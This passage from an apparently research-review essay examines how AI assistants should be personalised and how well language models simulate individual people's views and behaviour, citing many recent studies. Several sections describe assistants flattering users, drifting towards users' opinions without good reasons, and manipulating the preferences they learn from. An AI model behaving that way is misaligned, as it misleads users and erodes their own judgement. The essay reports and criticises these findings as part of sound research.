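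The researchers then simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each user had rated highest from both sets. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, mostly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Giving people what they ask for could therefore leave them hearing less from those they disagree with. There were only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a larger pool might have included more civil tweets from opponents.

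A later study suggests the result depends on which behaviour an algorithm learns from. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the personal values of 715 American users with the values expressed in their feeds. Users' own values had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted, so the algorithm tended slightly to favour values that users ranked lower.

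People's likes and reposts generally matched their values, but their replies matched them much less well, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the algorithm therefore learned to show people posts they would argue with. They haven't tested this directly, and only 149 participants provided usable data on their own engagement. In a replication, the correlation between users' values and the values the algorithm promoted was slightly positive for Republicans and still negative for Democrats.

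### Following choices

One argument for following choices is that users usually know more about their own circumstances than a developer does. Their choices also have consequences for them, whereas their survey answers usually don't. Following choices also stops a developer from overruling people for their own good. A user may pick longer replies because short ones leave out what he needs, and a developer who blamed weak willpower would serve him worse.

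But an assistant influences the choices it learns from. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) warns that a system that tries to satisfy people's current preferences may change or manipulate those preferences. If an assistant flatters Amira until ordinary feedback feels harsh, she will pick flattery even more often, and the assistant will have improved as measured by her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same mistake in advertising, where a system that shows people manipulative adverts may conclude from the sales that they really like the products.

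Different kinds of choice can also conflict, as they did in *PRISM-X*. On the social network X, following an account, liking a post and replying to one imply different preferences.

### Following stated wishes

A setting is an instruction as well as evidence. When Dennis asks for short answers, he is telling the assistant what to do, not predicting what he will click on, and he can check or change the setting whenever he likes. Following settings also lets people protect themselves from their own impulses. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' study of phone use did this by setting time limits. PRISM-X participants found written instructions the most acceptable basis for personalisation.

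But people don't foresee every situation in which their instructions will apply. When Dennis asked for short answers, he probably wasn't thinking about how to take a new medicine. An instruction may also be out of date, and there is no general reason to trust what he wanted in January over what he wants in June. Even a sincere request for short answers can mislead an assistant that takes it too literally, as PRISM's ratings suggested.

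### Following what people would endorse on reflection

Words and choices matter mainly as evidence of what a person really wants, so it makes sense to aim for that directly. Sometimes this is uncontroversial. If Amira asks for directions to a clinic that has closed, a good assistant will tell her it has closed, because she wouldn't want the directions if she knew. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss systems that would go further and infer what people would come to want if they thought harder about their values.

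An assistant becomes harder to check the further it goes beyond correcting facts. Nobody can observe what Amira would want after ideal reflection, and the answer may depend on what she reads first or whom she talks to. People's preferences also change for reasons other than better information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention people who take up an art form so that they will come to appreciate it, or who adopt a new way of life. Their later preferences aren't more correct than their earlier ones. Averaging preferences over time still requires someone to decide how much weight to give the person's past, present and future wishes.

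This approach also lets a developer justify overriding almost any objection by claiming that the user would agree after thinking it through. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine built to serve an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. An assistant can reduce this danger by presenting its guess about what someone would want as advice they are free to reject.

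### Following the norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences of any kind are the wrong target for a general assistant. They accept that preferences work well enough for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh cost against comfort. But an assistant that helps with everything will encounter preferences that change, conflict or don't exist yet. They propose that it instead follow the standards that suit its role, as we expect a good doctor or teacher to do.

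In their account, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or that a preference in one context applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It puts a person's underlying values ahead of a passing request that conflicts with them, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help a user harm someone.

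The paper argues that much of today's training already works this way. Developers often ask annotators to judge answers against standards such as helpfulness, truthfulness or harmlessness, rather than to report what they themselves would enjoy. For Amira, this approach fairly clearly means that the model should act as a good writing teacher would, being kind about her work but honest about its faults, however often she picked the flattering reply.

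It helps less with Dennis, since a good assistant can write short answers or long ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, and that the norms govern what it does with them. Deciding who chooses the norms is harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them, but people disagree about norms too. PRISM participants were divided over how human a model should seem and whether it should have guardrails. A single standard for good assistance could therefore suit most people and ignore the rest, as the pooled model does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let different systems follow different norms, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

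In practice, the four approaches often lead to similar behaviour. Dennis's assistant could give him a short answer and offer more detail, or ask him once whether he wants to change his setting. If it gets the length wrong, he loses a few seconds and can easily correct it, so there is little harm in learning from his choices. But the harm from flattery and dependence builds up slowly and the user may not notice it, so a developer has good reason to give less weight to clicks and more to what people say when they aren't in the middle of a conversation.

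### Limits on serving each person separately

Even if an assistant knew exactly what each person wanted, there would be reasons not to provide all of it. *Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk et al., 2023) proposes that governments set limits nobody can change, that companies providing a model can add their own rules, and that users can adjust the model within both. Users could then choose the tone and length of answers, but they couldn't make the model help with a crime. People would still disagree about where to draw the line, particularly for offensive jokes or one-sided political writing.

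One purpose of such limits is to protect people outside the conversation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. The writers of those stories might object, but nobody has asked them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto. They also suggest that the people harmful content would affect most should sometimes be the ones to judge it. A user who doesn't mind jokes about disabled people is a poor judge of how much those jokes hurt Ruth.

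Serving each person separately could also weaken pluralism. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a model can represent a wide range of views across all its users while simply agreeing with each of them. Suppose Ruth tells an assistant that car-free streets would shut her out of the city centre, Dennis tells it that they would make the city safer, and it agrees with both. Across the whole city, the assistant's answers match the residents' views very well, but neither Ruth nor Dennis has heard the other's reasons.

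Training on choices can encourage this, since people often prefer an answer that agrees with them, and fine-tuning made the models in *PRISM-X* more sycophantic. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want models, within a conversation, to acknowledge when a view is one of several reasonable ones, point out disagreements instead of downplaying them, and change position only in response to a new reason. The model should reconsider if Dennis points to a traffic study it hadn't taken into account, but it shouldn't give way if he merely repeats himself more angrily.

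Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on questions about disputed values, and found that both often moved towards the user's view without giving good reasons. The test was small, with 198 cases for one model and 100 for the other, and newer models have since replaced both. Scoring also required deciding what counts as a good reason, which the researchers accept is also disputable.

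The argument doesn't mean an assistant should constantly challenge people. If Ruth asks for help writing a letter against the plan, she wants the best version of her case, and a paragraph on the benefits of cycling would distract from it. But if she asks what the assistant thinks of the plan, it can answer faithfully by starting with her concerns about access and then explaining why other residents support the plan.

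### What developers have published

Several developers now publish documents describing how their models should treat users, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says the company intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A 2025 version of the Model Spec instructs the assistant to push back politely when a request goes against the user's best interests.

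When instructions conflict, OpenAI's models are supposed to follow a "chain of command". OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products with its models, then those from users. Users can therefore change the model's behaviour only within limits set by OpenAI and developers, much as Kirk and colleagues proposed.

The chain of command ranks instructions, and picking the longer of two replies isn't an instruction. Dennis's setting therefore takes priority over his clicks, unless he sends a message asking for something different. His clicks could still matter if a developer used them to train a later model. The commitment about time also depends on knowing which time is beneficial. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues shows that a company can't learn this from records of how long people stay, so it needs other evidence, such as surveys.

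*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) relies more on what people would endorse on reflection. It asks Anthropic's models to consider a person's deeper goals and long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate request, to avoid flattery, and to encourage reliance only when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may be happy to rely on the model and never learn to write it themselves. The document also asks the models to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, which limits how far the models should act on their own idea of what is good for someone.

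Such documents describe what a company intends, but a model may behave differently. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude won't always live up to the constitution. Anthropic has promised to be open about the differences, including in the reports it publishes about its models.

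## Can current models reproduce the differences between people?

Developers often test personalised assistants on simulated users, which are language models told to answer as particular people would. These tests are informative only if the simulated people differ from one another in the ways real people do. A steerable model needs much the same ability, because it has to work out what one person would want and how that differs from what another would want.

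### Measuring the match

A common measure of how well a model reproduces a group's answers is total variation distance (TVD). For each possible answer, we take the gap between the share of people who give it and the share of the model's responses that give it. We then add up the gaps, ignoring their signs, and halve the total:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Here P(y) is the share of people who give answer y, and Q(y) is the share of the model's answers that are y. The result is the fraction of the model's answers that would have to change for the two sets of shares to match. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

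For the two equal groups that Wu and Bodhwani imagined, whose figures the model swapped, the distances are:

| | People choosing A | Model choosing A | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.8 | 0.2 | ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6 |
| Second group | 0.2 | 0.8 | ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6 |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A model can also match the spread of answers within a group exactly and still predict individuals less accurately than a model that ignores their differences. Suppose 80% of the first group chose A, and a better model has exactly 80% of the group's simulated members choose A, but picks them at random. Its TVD for the group is 0, yet it gives the right answer for only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the individuals. Answering A for everyone would be right for 80% of them.

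Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, turned TVD into a score for how well models predict groups' answers, using 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

U gives every answer an equal share. If people split 80–20 and the model predicts 65–35, its TVD is 0.15, compared with 0.3 for an even split, so it scores 50. (In practice, the benchmark divides by the average for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people are evenly split.)

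The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than predicting an even split. The leading models scored lower when they predicted a particular group's answers instead of the general population's, by an average of 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 1.2 points for those defined by gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot for this test, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better, since scores rose with model size and general knowledge.

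### Simulated PRISM participants

*PRISM-X* repeated its experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The prompt contained the person's demographic details, their written instructions for an ideal AI and their description of their own values. In the easier version, the simulated user ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations with them. In the harder version, it ranked them after holding its own conversations with them.

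Both versions recovered the overall ranking well. The researchers used the simulated and human rankings to estimate how strongly people favoured each model. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99 in the easier version and 0.98 in the harder one, but these figures are less impressive than they sound because there were only four models to compare. The easier version also reversed the order of the individual and pooled models, which people had favoured almost equally.

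The simulated users did much worse at matching individuals. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs, and tau is the share of those pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and random ones average 0.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order (approximate) | Same favourite |
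|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, shown the real conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| Simulated user, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |

The last row compares two judgements that people made in the same sitting, so it may overstate how consistent they would be over weeks.

Even the 56% may not reflect any knowledge of individual participants. Guessing the overall order of the individual, pooled and generic models for every participant would also have been right for about 56% of the pairs.

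The order in which the simulated users saw the models also affected their rankings. In the harder version, they ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, compared with 24% and 29% for people. The researchers shuffled the order, so this bias largely cancelled out in the overall ranking, but it still distorted each individual ranking.

The conversations also differed. Simulated users drifted towards general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while real participants also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. An AI judge scored the simulated users' flattery and agreement at 3.4 out of 10, compared with 1.2 for people. A flattering message from a simulated user made the model slightly less flattering in its next reply, so a developer who tested only on simulated users would have missed how flattery builds up in real conversations.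 GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers note that newer methods of simulating users are considerably more advanced.

### Predicting the person or the average

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tests whether a model captures anything about a person beyond what people say on average. Suppose the average answer to a question is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Dennis answers 80. A model that predicts 60 for everybody is only 20 points off for Dennis, which looks fairly accurate, but it misses everything that distinguishes him, which is his deviation of +20 from the average.

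The researchers compared models' predictions with people's answers in four public datasets. In all four, the average of other people's answers predicted a person's answer more accurately than the language model did, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The average has an advantage because it requires other people's answers to the same question. But the models' predictions also accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in how people's answers deviated from the average. The lowest figure came from a dataset with over 400,000 participants, 55,751 of whom were in this part of the analysis.

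No model could predict all of the variation, because people don't always give the same answer twice. One dataset included about 2,000 people who answered the same questions on two occasions, typically four weeks apart. Among them, 61.2% of the variation in deviations was stable and the rest was noise. GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 5.3%.

Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions. People's general tendency to give higher or lower answers made up 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points. The other 54.8 came from differences on individual questions, such as a person's unusually strong support for one policy and unusually weak support for another. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it.

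Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found similar limits in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which tested "digital twins", models prompted with one real person's answers to more than 500 questions. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as privacy, hiring and sharing news.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
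|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer was to the person's, with 1 being exact. The correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. The extra information helped the model tell people apart a little better, but its answers were hardly any closer to people's own than those based on 14 demographic details.

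The twins also varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Most of the results are for GPT-4.1, and switching to GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve them overall. Ahn and colleagues used these data as one of their four datasets, so the two studies share some of their evidence.

### Beliefs that fit together too neatly

People's opinions on different subjects are only loosely related. Ruth might oppose car-free streets, support higher taxes and go to church every week. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) tested whether simulated people's opinions are as loosely related as real people's. They compared 28 language models with American adults in the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions about attitudes.

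The simulated people's beliefs were much more tightly connected than real people's. More of the variation lay along one main dimension, and the weaker patterns that cut across it in the human data were missing. Accounting for demographic traits weakened the connections far more among simulated people than among real ones, so the models were relying heavily on demographics to link beliefs.

A model with this fault would be too confident about people it has little information about. It might infer Ruth's view of taxes from her view of car-free streets, even though the two are only weakly related. The fault can also look like a strength, because data with clear patterns are easier to interpret. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that evaluators should count a cleaner structure in simulated answers than in human ones as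 a failure.

### How labels turn into stereotypes

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured how much models read into a description. They described each of 14,000 European Social Survey participants from 28 countries to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, using details such as country and personal values. The models then answered 15 attitude questions as each person.

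The descriptions accounted for 19% of the variation in the real people's answers. They produced variation in the models' answers equal to 62% of the human total for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The models' answers therefore varied with the descriptions two to three times as much as the real people's answers did.

| Average correlation with | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini | The real person |
|---|---|---|---|
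| The typical answer for someone with that description | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| The real person's answer | 0.28 | 0.26 | – |

The models were closer to the typical answer than real people were, but they were poor at predicting the answers of the person described. The 0.44 is also a rough upper limit on how well they could have done, because a model that used these descriptions perfectly would predict the typical answer every time, and its predictions would have a correlation of about 0.44 with individual people's answers. The descriptions lack the information needed to exceed that limit, but the models fell short of it because of how they used the information they had.

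Both models relied on whichever detail was closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers removed the most influential detail, the second most influential usually took its place. Asking the same question repeatedly didn't restore the missing variety either, because the models' answers varied between attempts only 12% as much as answers vary between people with the same description.

More detailed labels can worsen models' answers for people they already represent poorly. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave two open chat models descriptions of American participants in the World Values Survey. Overall, the descriptions did not clearly improve the models' answers. They had little effect on most questions but distorted the answers to a few, and this disproportionately affected underrepresented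 groups.

### What training for helpfulness changes

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant also makes it a slightly worse predictor of human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They compared how much probability Qwen, Llama and Olmo models gave to participants' actual responses before and after this training.

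The untuned version did better in almost every comparison. The average loss from tuning was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step. But the loss has grown, and in the Qwen family the loss from instruction tuning rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the untuned models kept improving.

One possible cause is that tuned models give too much probability to a single answer. In *SimBench*, Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed, but made them worse on the questions that divided people most. The break-even point was roughly a 76–24 split on a yes-or-no question. We would expect this if preference fine-tuning turns mild majorities into near-certainties, as it did with the 62% preference for short answers.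 But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because Binz and colleagues found that a model's top guess was right less often after tuning, and overconfidence alone wouldn't change that.

The two studies found different net effects from tuning, as the larger tuned models in *SimBench* did better overall than the untuned ones. This may be because *SimBench* let tuned models state percentages for a whole group, which requires following instructions, while Psych-201 tested predictions of one person's next response.

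*Spectrum Tuning* found that instruction tuning made models less accurate at adapting to examples in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot answer a particular person would prefer, so personalised assistants may lose less accuracy than these totals suggest.

Training on human behaviour can reverse some of the damage. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a Llama model trained on psychology experiments, and found that it predicted people better than the original Llama model did, even in new experiments. But the digital twins Peng and colleagues built with Centaur performed worse than those built with GPT-4.1.

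Fine-tuning can make a model's answers more varied but make the model worse at predicting who holds which view. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that another team had fine-tuned on people's earlier answers. After fine-tuning, its predictions varied 93% as much as people's answers, up from 63%, but it recovered less than half as much of the question-specific differences between people as before.

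### What a description leaves out

A model can't infer a person's preference from unrelated information. Binz and colleagues gave models participants' age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, but this hardly changed how well the models predicted individuals. Such details are only weakly related to how someone will behave in a particular experiment.

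The results of Ahn and colleagues also suggest that it matters how relevant the personas are to the question. On ten questions about support for government policies, the model recovered about a quarter of the question-specific differences between people. On 29 questions about other topics, it recovered less than 1%, although people's stable differences on those questions were almost as large. The personas may have contained more information relevant to policy, or the model may have been better at using that information.

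Models seem to leave some information unused. In the digital twin data, GPT-4.1 accounted for 4.4% of the variation in people's deviations from the average. A simple regression on the same personal records accounted for 9.0%, though it also learned from other participants' answers to each question.

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that even an extremely detailed description of a person wouldn't be enough to simulate them, because people behave differently in different circumstances. They prove, under two assumptions, that simulations based on fixed descriptions can't reproduce the part of a population's behaviour that is specific to that population and its situation. Including the situation in a simulated user's description might avoid this problem.

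### The best results so far

The best evidence that models can imitate individuals comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which the team has since updated with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys, then answered many of the questions again two weeks later. The researchers gave the model different parts of this material, excluding the questions it had to predict, and asked it to predict the participants' answers to the General Social Survey.

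| Method of prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for every person | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned, with the interview and surveys | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographic details were only about one percentage point more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. With the interview and surveys, Claude closed two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and people's consistency in their own answers. The fine-tuned model closed almost four fifths of that gap, but it had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions.

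The additional information also made the simulated population more realistic. With demographic details alone, the simulated answers varied 70% as much as people's, and 43% of the variation lay along one dimension, compared with 14% for people. With the interviews and surveys, these figures improved to 87% and 24%. But predictions of choices in economic games did not improve.

These results are much better than those for digital twins, probably in part because the information was more relevant. According to the researchers, the interviews contained direct answers to about 10% of the survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about 40%. A much shorter interview might be nearly as useful, since randomly removing 80% of each transcript reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

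It may also be possible to correct a poor simulation afterwards. In *SYN-DIGITS*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini predict how 500 people would rate 250 films, based on their ratings of 250 others. The predictions for each film had an average correlation of only 0.35 with the real ratings. The researchers then used the simulated ratings to learn how opinions of different films go together. For example, if simulated people who liked one thriller also tended to like another, the method would predict that a real person who liked the first would like the second. Applying these relationships to people's real ratings of the other films raised the average correlation to 0.52, without using any real ratings of the film being predicted. Adding the same real ratings to the model's prompt raised it only to 0.41.

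The correction works because a model can be wrong about a person and still be roughly right about which tastes go together. It would suit an assistant that already has many ratings from each user. It can't replace asking people, though, because it needs some of Ruth's own answers before it can apply the relationships between tastes to her.

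## Can current models reproduce the gap between what people say and do?

Dennis asks for short answers in his settings but then picks the longer reply, and a good simulation of him would do the same. If the simulation picked the short reply every time, a developer who tested an assistant on it would conclude that following people's settings always works. Researchers who check simulated people only against survey answers would miss this error.

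A simulation has to match what people say, what they do, and how closely the two go together. It can get the first two right and still get the link wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 80 say they are worried about climate change and 40 donate to a tree-planting charity. These invented figures show how the same totals can hide different links:

| | Worried, donated | Worried, didn't donate | Not worried, donated | Not worried, didn't donate | Correlation |
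|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 46 | 6 | 14 | 0.10 |
| Simulation | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0.41 |

Suppose a campaign makes ten of the unworried people worried, and they start to behave like the other worried people. Among real people, each person's chance of donating rises from 30% to 42.5%, which yields about one extra donor. In the simulation, it rises from 0% to 50%, which yields five.

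*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* proposes measuring this error by comparing the gap between words and actions in simulated people with the gap in real people. The paper counts a simulation as a failure if it is more consistent than real people. Its authors, some of whom work for the company Artificial Societies, know of no checks of simulated samples against real behaviour outside laboratory tasks and economic games.

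A simulation can produce a weak link between what people say and do by accident. If this one had chosen its 40 donors at random, the correlation would have been about 0, which is closer to the human 0.10 than 0.41 is, but its choices would not have predicted who donates. A good simulation therefore also has to predict which people will act differently from what they say.

### Climate beliefs and planted trees

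The largest test of this kind uses an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and could work on an online task to have up to eight trees planted. Most first went through one of 11 interventions, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter from their future self.

Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulate every participant. The models received each person's age, gender, country, education, household possessions and politics, and the person's estimate of the share of climate scientists who agree that humans cause climate change, plus the text of any intervention. The models predicted beliefs and actions separately.

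The models were good at predicting what people said on average. For belief, their errors in country averages were less than one point out of 100. They were much worse at predicting actions. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini overestimated tree planting by about 14 and 8 points on the same scale, and Claude underestimated it by 13. For individuals, the typical error was 16 to 18 points for belief and 40 to 43 for action. A simple linear regression fitted to the human data was also off by about 40 points for action, so these profiles contain little information about who will plant trees.

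The link between belief and action was much too strong. Li and Ji's main results on this are for GPT-4o-mini, with three different prompts:

| | Correlation between belief and action |
|---|---|
| People | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini, given the person's profile | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini, also given answers from six similar people | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to reason from values to behaviour | 0.75 |

Squaring these correlations shows that belief accounts for about 1% of the variation in action among people, but 56% in the simulation with the reasoning prompt. That prompt follows a psychological theory in which values shape beliefs, beliefs create a sense of obligation, and obligation leads to action, so it practically tells the model to make the simulated people act on their beliefs.

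Li and Ji had picked the two longer prompts from five candidates because those prompts predicted individual answers most accurately in a trial on 5,093 participants. A developer who chose a prompt the same way would have made the link less realistic without noticing.

In countries where an intervention changed people's beliefs more, it did not tend to change their actions more (the correlation between the two effects was −0.03). Among people simulated with the reasoning prompt, the correlation was 0.82, so a government that tested a campaign on them would expect changing people's beliefs to change their behaviour too.

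Li and Ji also tested two instructions meant to make the model link views and behaviour less closely, using three of the interventions. In one, they told the model that views and everyday behaviour are related but distinct, and that it should infer them separately. This did not consistently improve its estimates of how the interventions affected action. In the other, they told it that behaviour often changes less, or more slowly, than views do because of habit, cost and social context. The error in its estimates then fell from 1.36 to 1.20 points for the message about scientific consensus and barely changed for a message about social norms. For the letter from the future self, the error rose from 0.24 to 0.88 because the model went from overestimating the effect to underestimating it. These figures concern the effects of interventions, so they don't show whether either instruction brought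 the correlation closer to 0.11.

The human correlation is also low partly because of what the experiment measured. Belief in climate change is a general attitude and planting trees in one online task is a single act, so the principle of compatibility predicts a weak correlation between them. The correlation may be much higher for other behaviours, and a good simulation would have to reproduce that too.

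### Why best guesses fit together too well

Some of the excess may come from how Li and Ji ran the models. They used a setting that makes a model output its most probable words, so each simulated answer was close to a best guess. Best guesses about two things can be far more strongly correlated than the things themselves.

Suppose political outlook explains 20% of the variation in people's climate beliefs and 5% of the variation in their actions, and nothing else connects the two. The correlation between belief and action is then

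√(0.20 × 0.05) = 0.10

If a model knows only each person's politics and uses that information perfectly, its best guesses about belief and action both depend on politics alone, so they rise and fall together and have a correlation of 1. The model leaves out everything else that affects people, such as being busy that day, and these other influences keep the human correlation low.

Li and Ji's results partly fit this explanation, because the simulated answers varied less than people's for every model and every outcome. The remedy would be to have the model draw each answer at random from its range of plausible answers. But running a model with more randomness might not be enough, since the models that Suchecki and Florès tested gave very similar answers when asked repeatedly. Those models also inferred too much from descriptions, which would strengthen the link even if the answers varied more.

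### False claims and private data

The same fault appears with misinformation. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) used three surveys with 1,571 participants in the United States and South Korea. Participants rated how accurate they found false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and how willing they would be to share them. People sometimes share claims they don't believe, for example because they find them entertaining.

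| Subject of the claims | Correlation in people | Correlation in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Climate change | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Pandemic politics | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The simulated people were also far too predictable. Their profiles accounted for 58% to 87% of the variation in their answers, compared with 4% to 23% for real people. The models relied heavily on attitudes such as trust in science and made little use of information about whom each person talked to, even though that information helped predict real people's answers.

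Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of several models before calculating these correlations. Averaging reduces random variation, so a single model would probably show a somewhat weaker correlation. Their survey also measured people's stated willingness to share rather than actual sharing, so it compares one self-report with another. The gap between what people believe and what they actually share could be wider.

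Li and Ji tested only lightweight models, and they acknowledge that larger or newer ones might do better. The closest evidence on models from 2026 concerns privacy, where people's worries are known to be a poor predictor of what they disclose. One participant agreed that it usually bothers them when online companies ask for personal information, but also reported often giving chatbots details such as a name or email address.

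*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, information about 1,000 participants from five earlier studies. The models then predicted how each person had answered 7 to 10 questions about sharing data. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time on the five-point scales that three of the studies used.

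Knowing people's stated privacy attitudes helped the models, but these attitudes alone were often not the most useful information. Bigger models, more reasoning and prompts based on privacy theories made almost no difference. The models did worst on people with a lot of AI experience, who are also the most likely to use a personalised assistant.

This suggests that newer models have not solved the problem, but it is not a direct test. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the models overestimated or underestimated the link between attitudes and sharing. The answers also came from surveys, so people may have misremembered how often they shared details such as an email address, and nobody checked the chats.

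### Models have gaps of their own

Other studies test whether a model that is not imitating anyone makes choices that match the principles it endorses. They usually find a gap, which can look like evidence that models share a human weakness.

*Alignment Revisited* put 23 general questions to models, each in ten different wordings, to find which principle their answers favoured. It then presented specific situations and counted how often the models' choices followed that principle. If a model's answers favoured a principle in 90% of the wordings but its choices followed it in 50% of the situations, the deviation would be 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

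Some of these deviations may not be inconsistencies. For example, the model answered a general question about whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when they choose a partner. It then had to choose, as a man called Peter, between a very attractive woman and a woman who earned more. Someone could consistently believe that most people put looks first and that Peter wouldn't.

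Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested seven models on 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, across 12 countries and 11 areas of life. A model first rated its agreement with a value, then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The researchers generated 14,784 such actions, and human reviewers checked samples of them.

The researchers' main measure, the F1 score, runs from 0 to 1 and ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. These scores make the gap look larger than it is. The score measures how well a model's rejections of values matched its rejections of actions, and rejections were rare, since 70% to 80% of responses expressed agreement. Counted directly, the models' answers conflicted in 14% to 19% of 7,392 cases, and the rates for the models with the best and worst F1 scores differed by less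 than four percentage points.

The models' mismatches also differed in direction. In nearly all of GPT-3.5-turbo's, it rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4's were mostly the reverse. In one mismatch, a model endorsed loyalty in an American religious setting but chose to criticise members of its religious group publicly when it disagreed with them. Plenty of loyal people would do the same, so this mismatch may also come from comparing a general value with a specific act.

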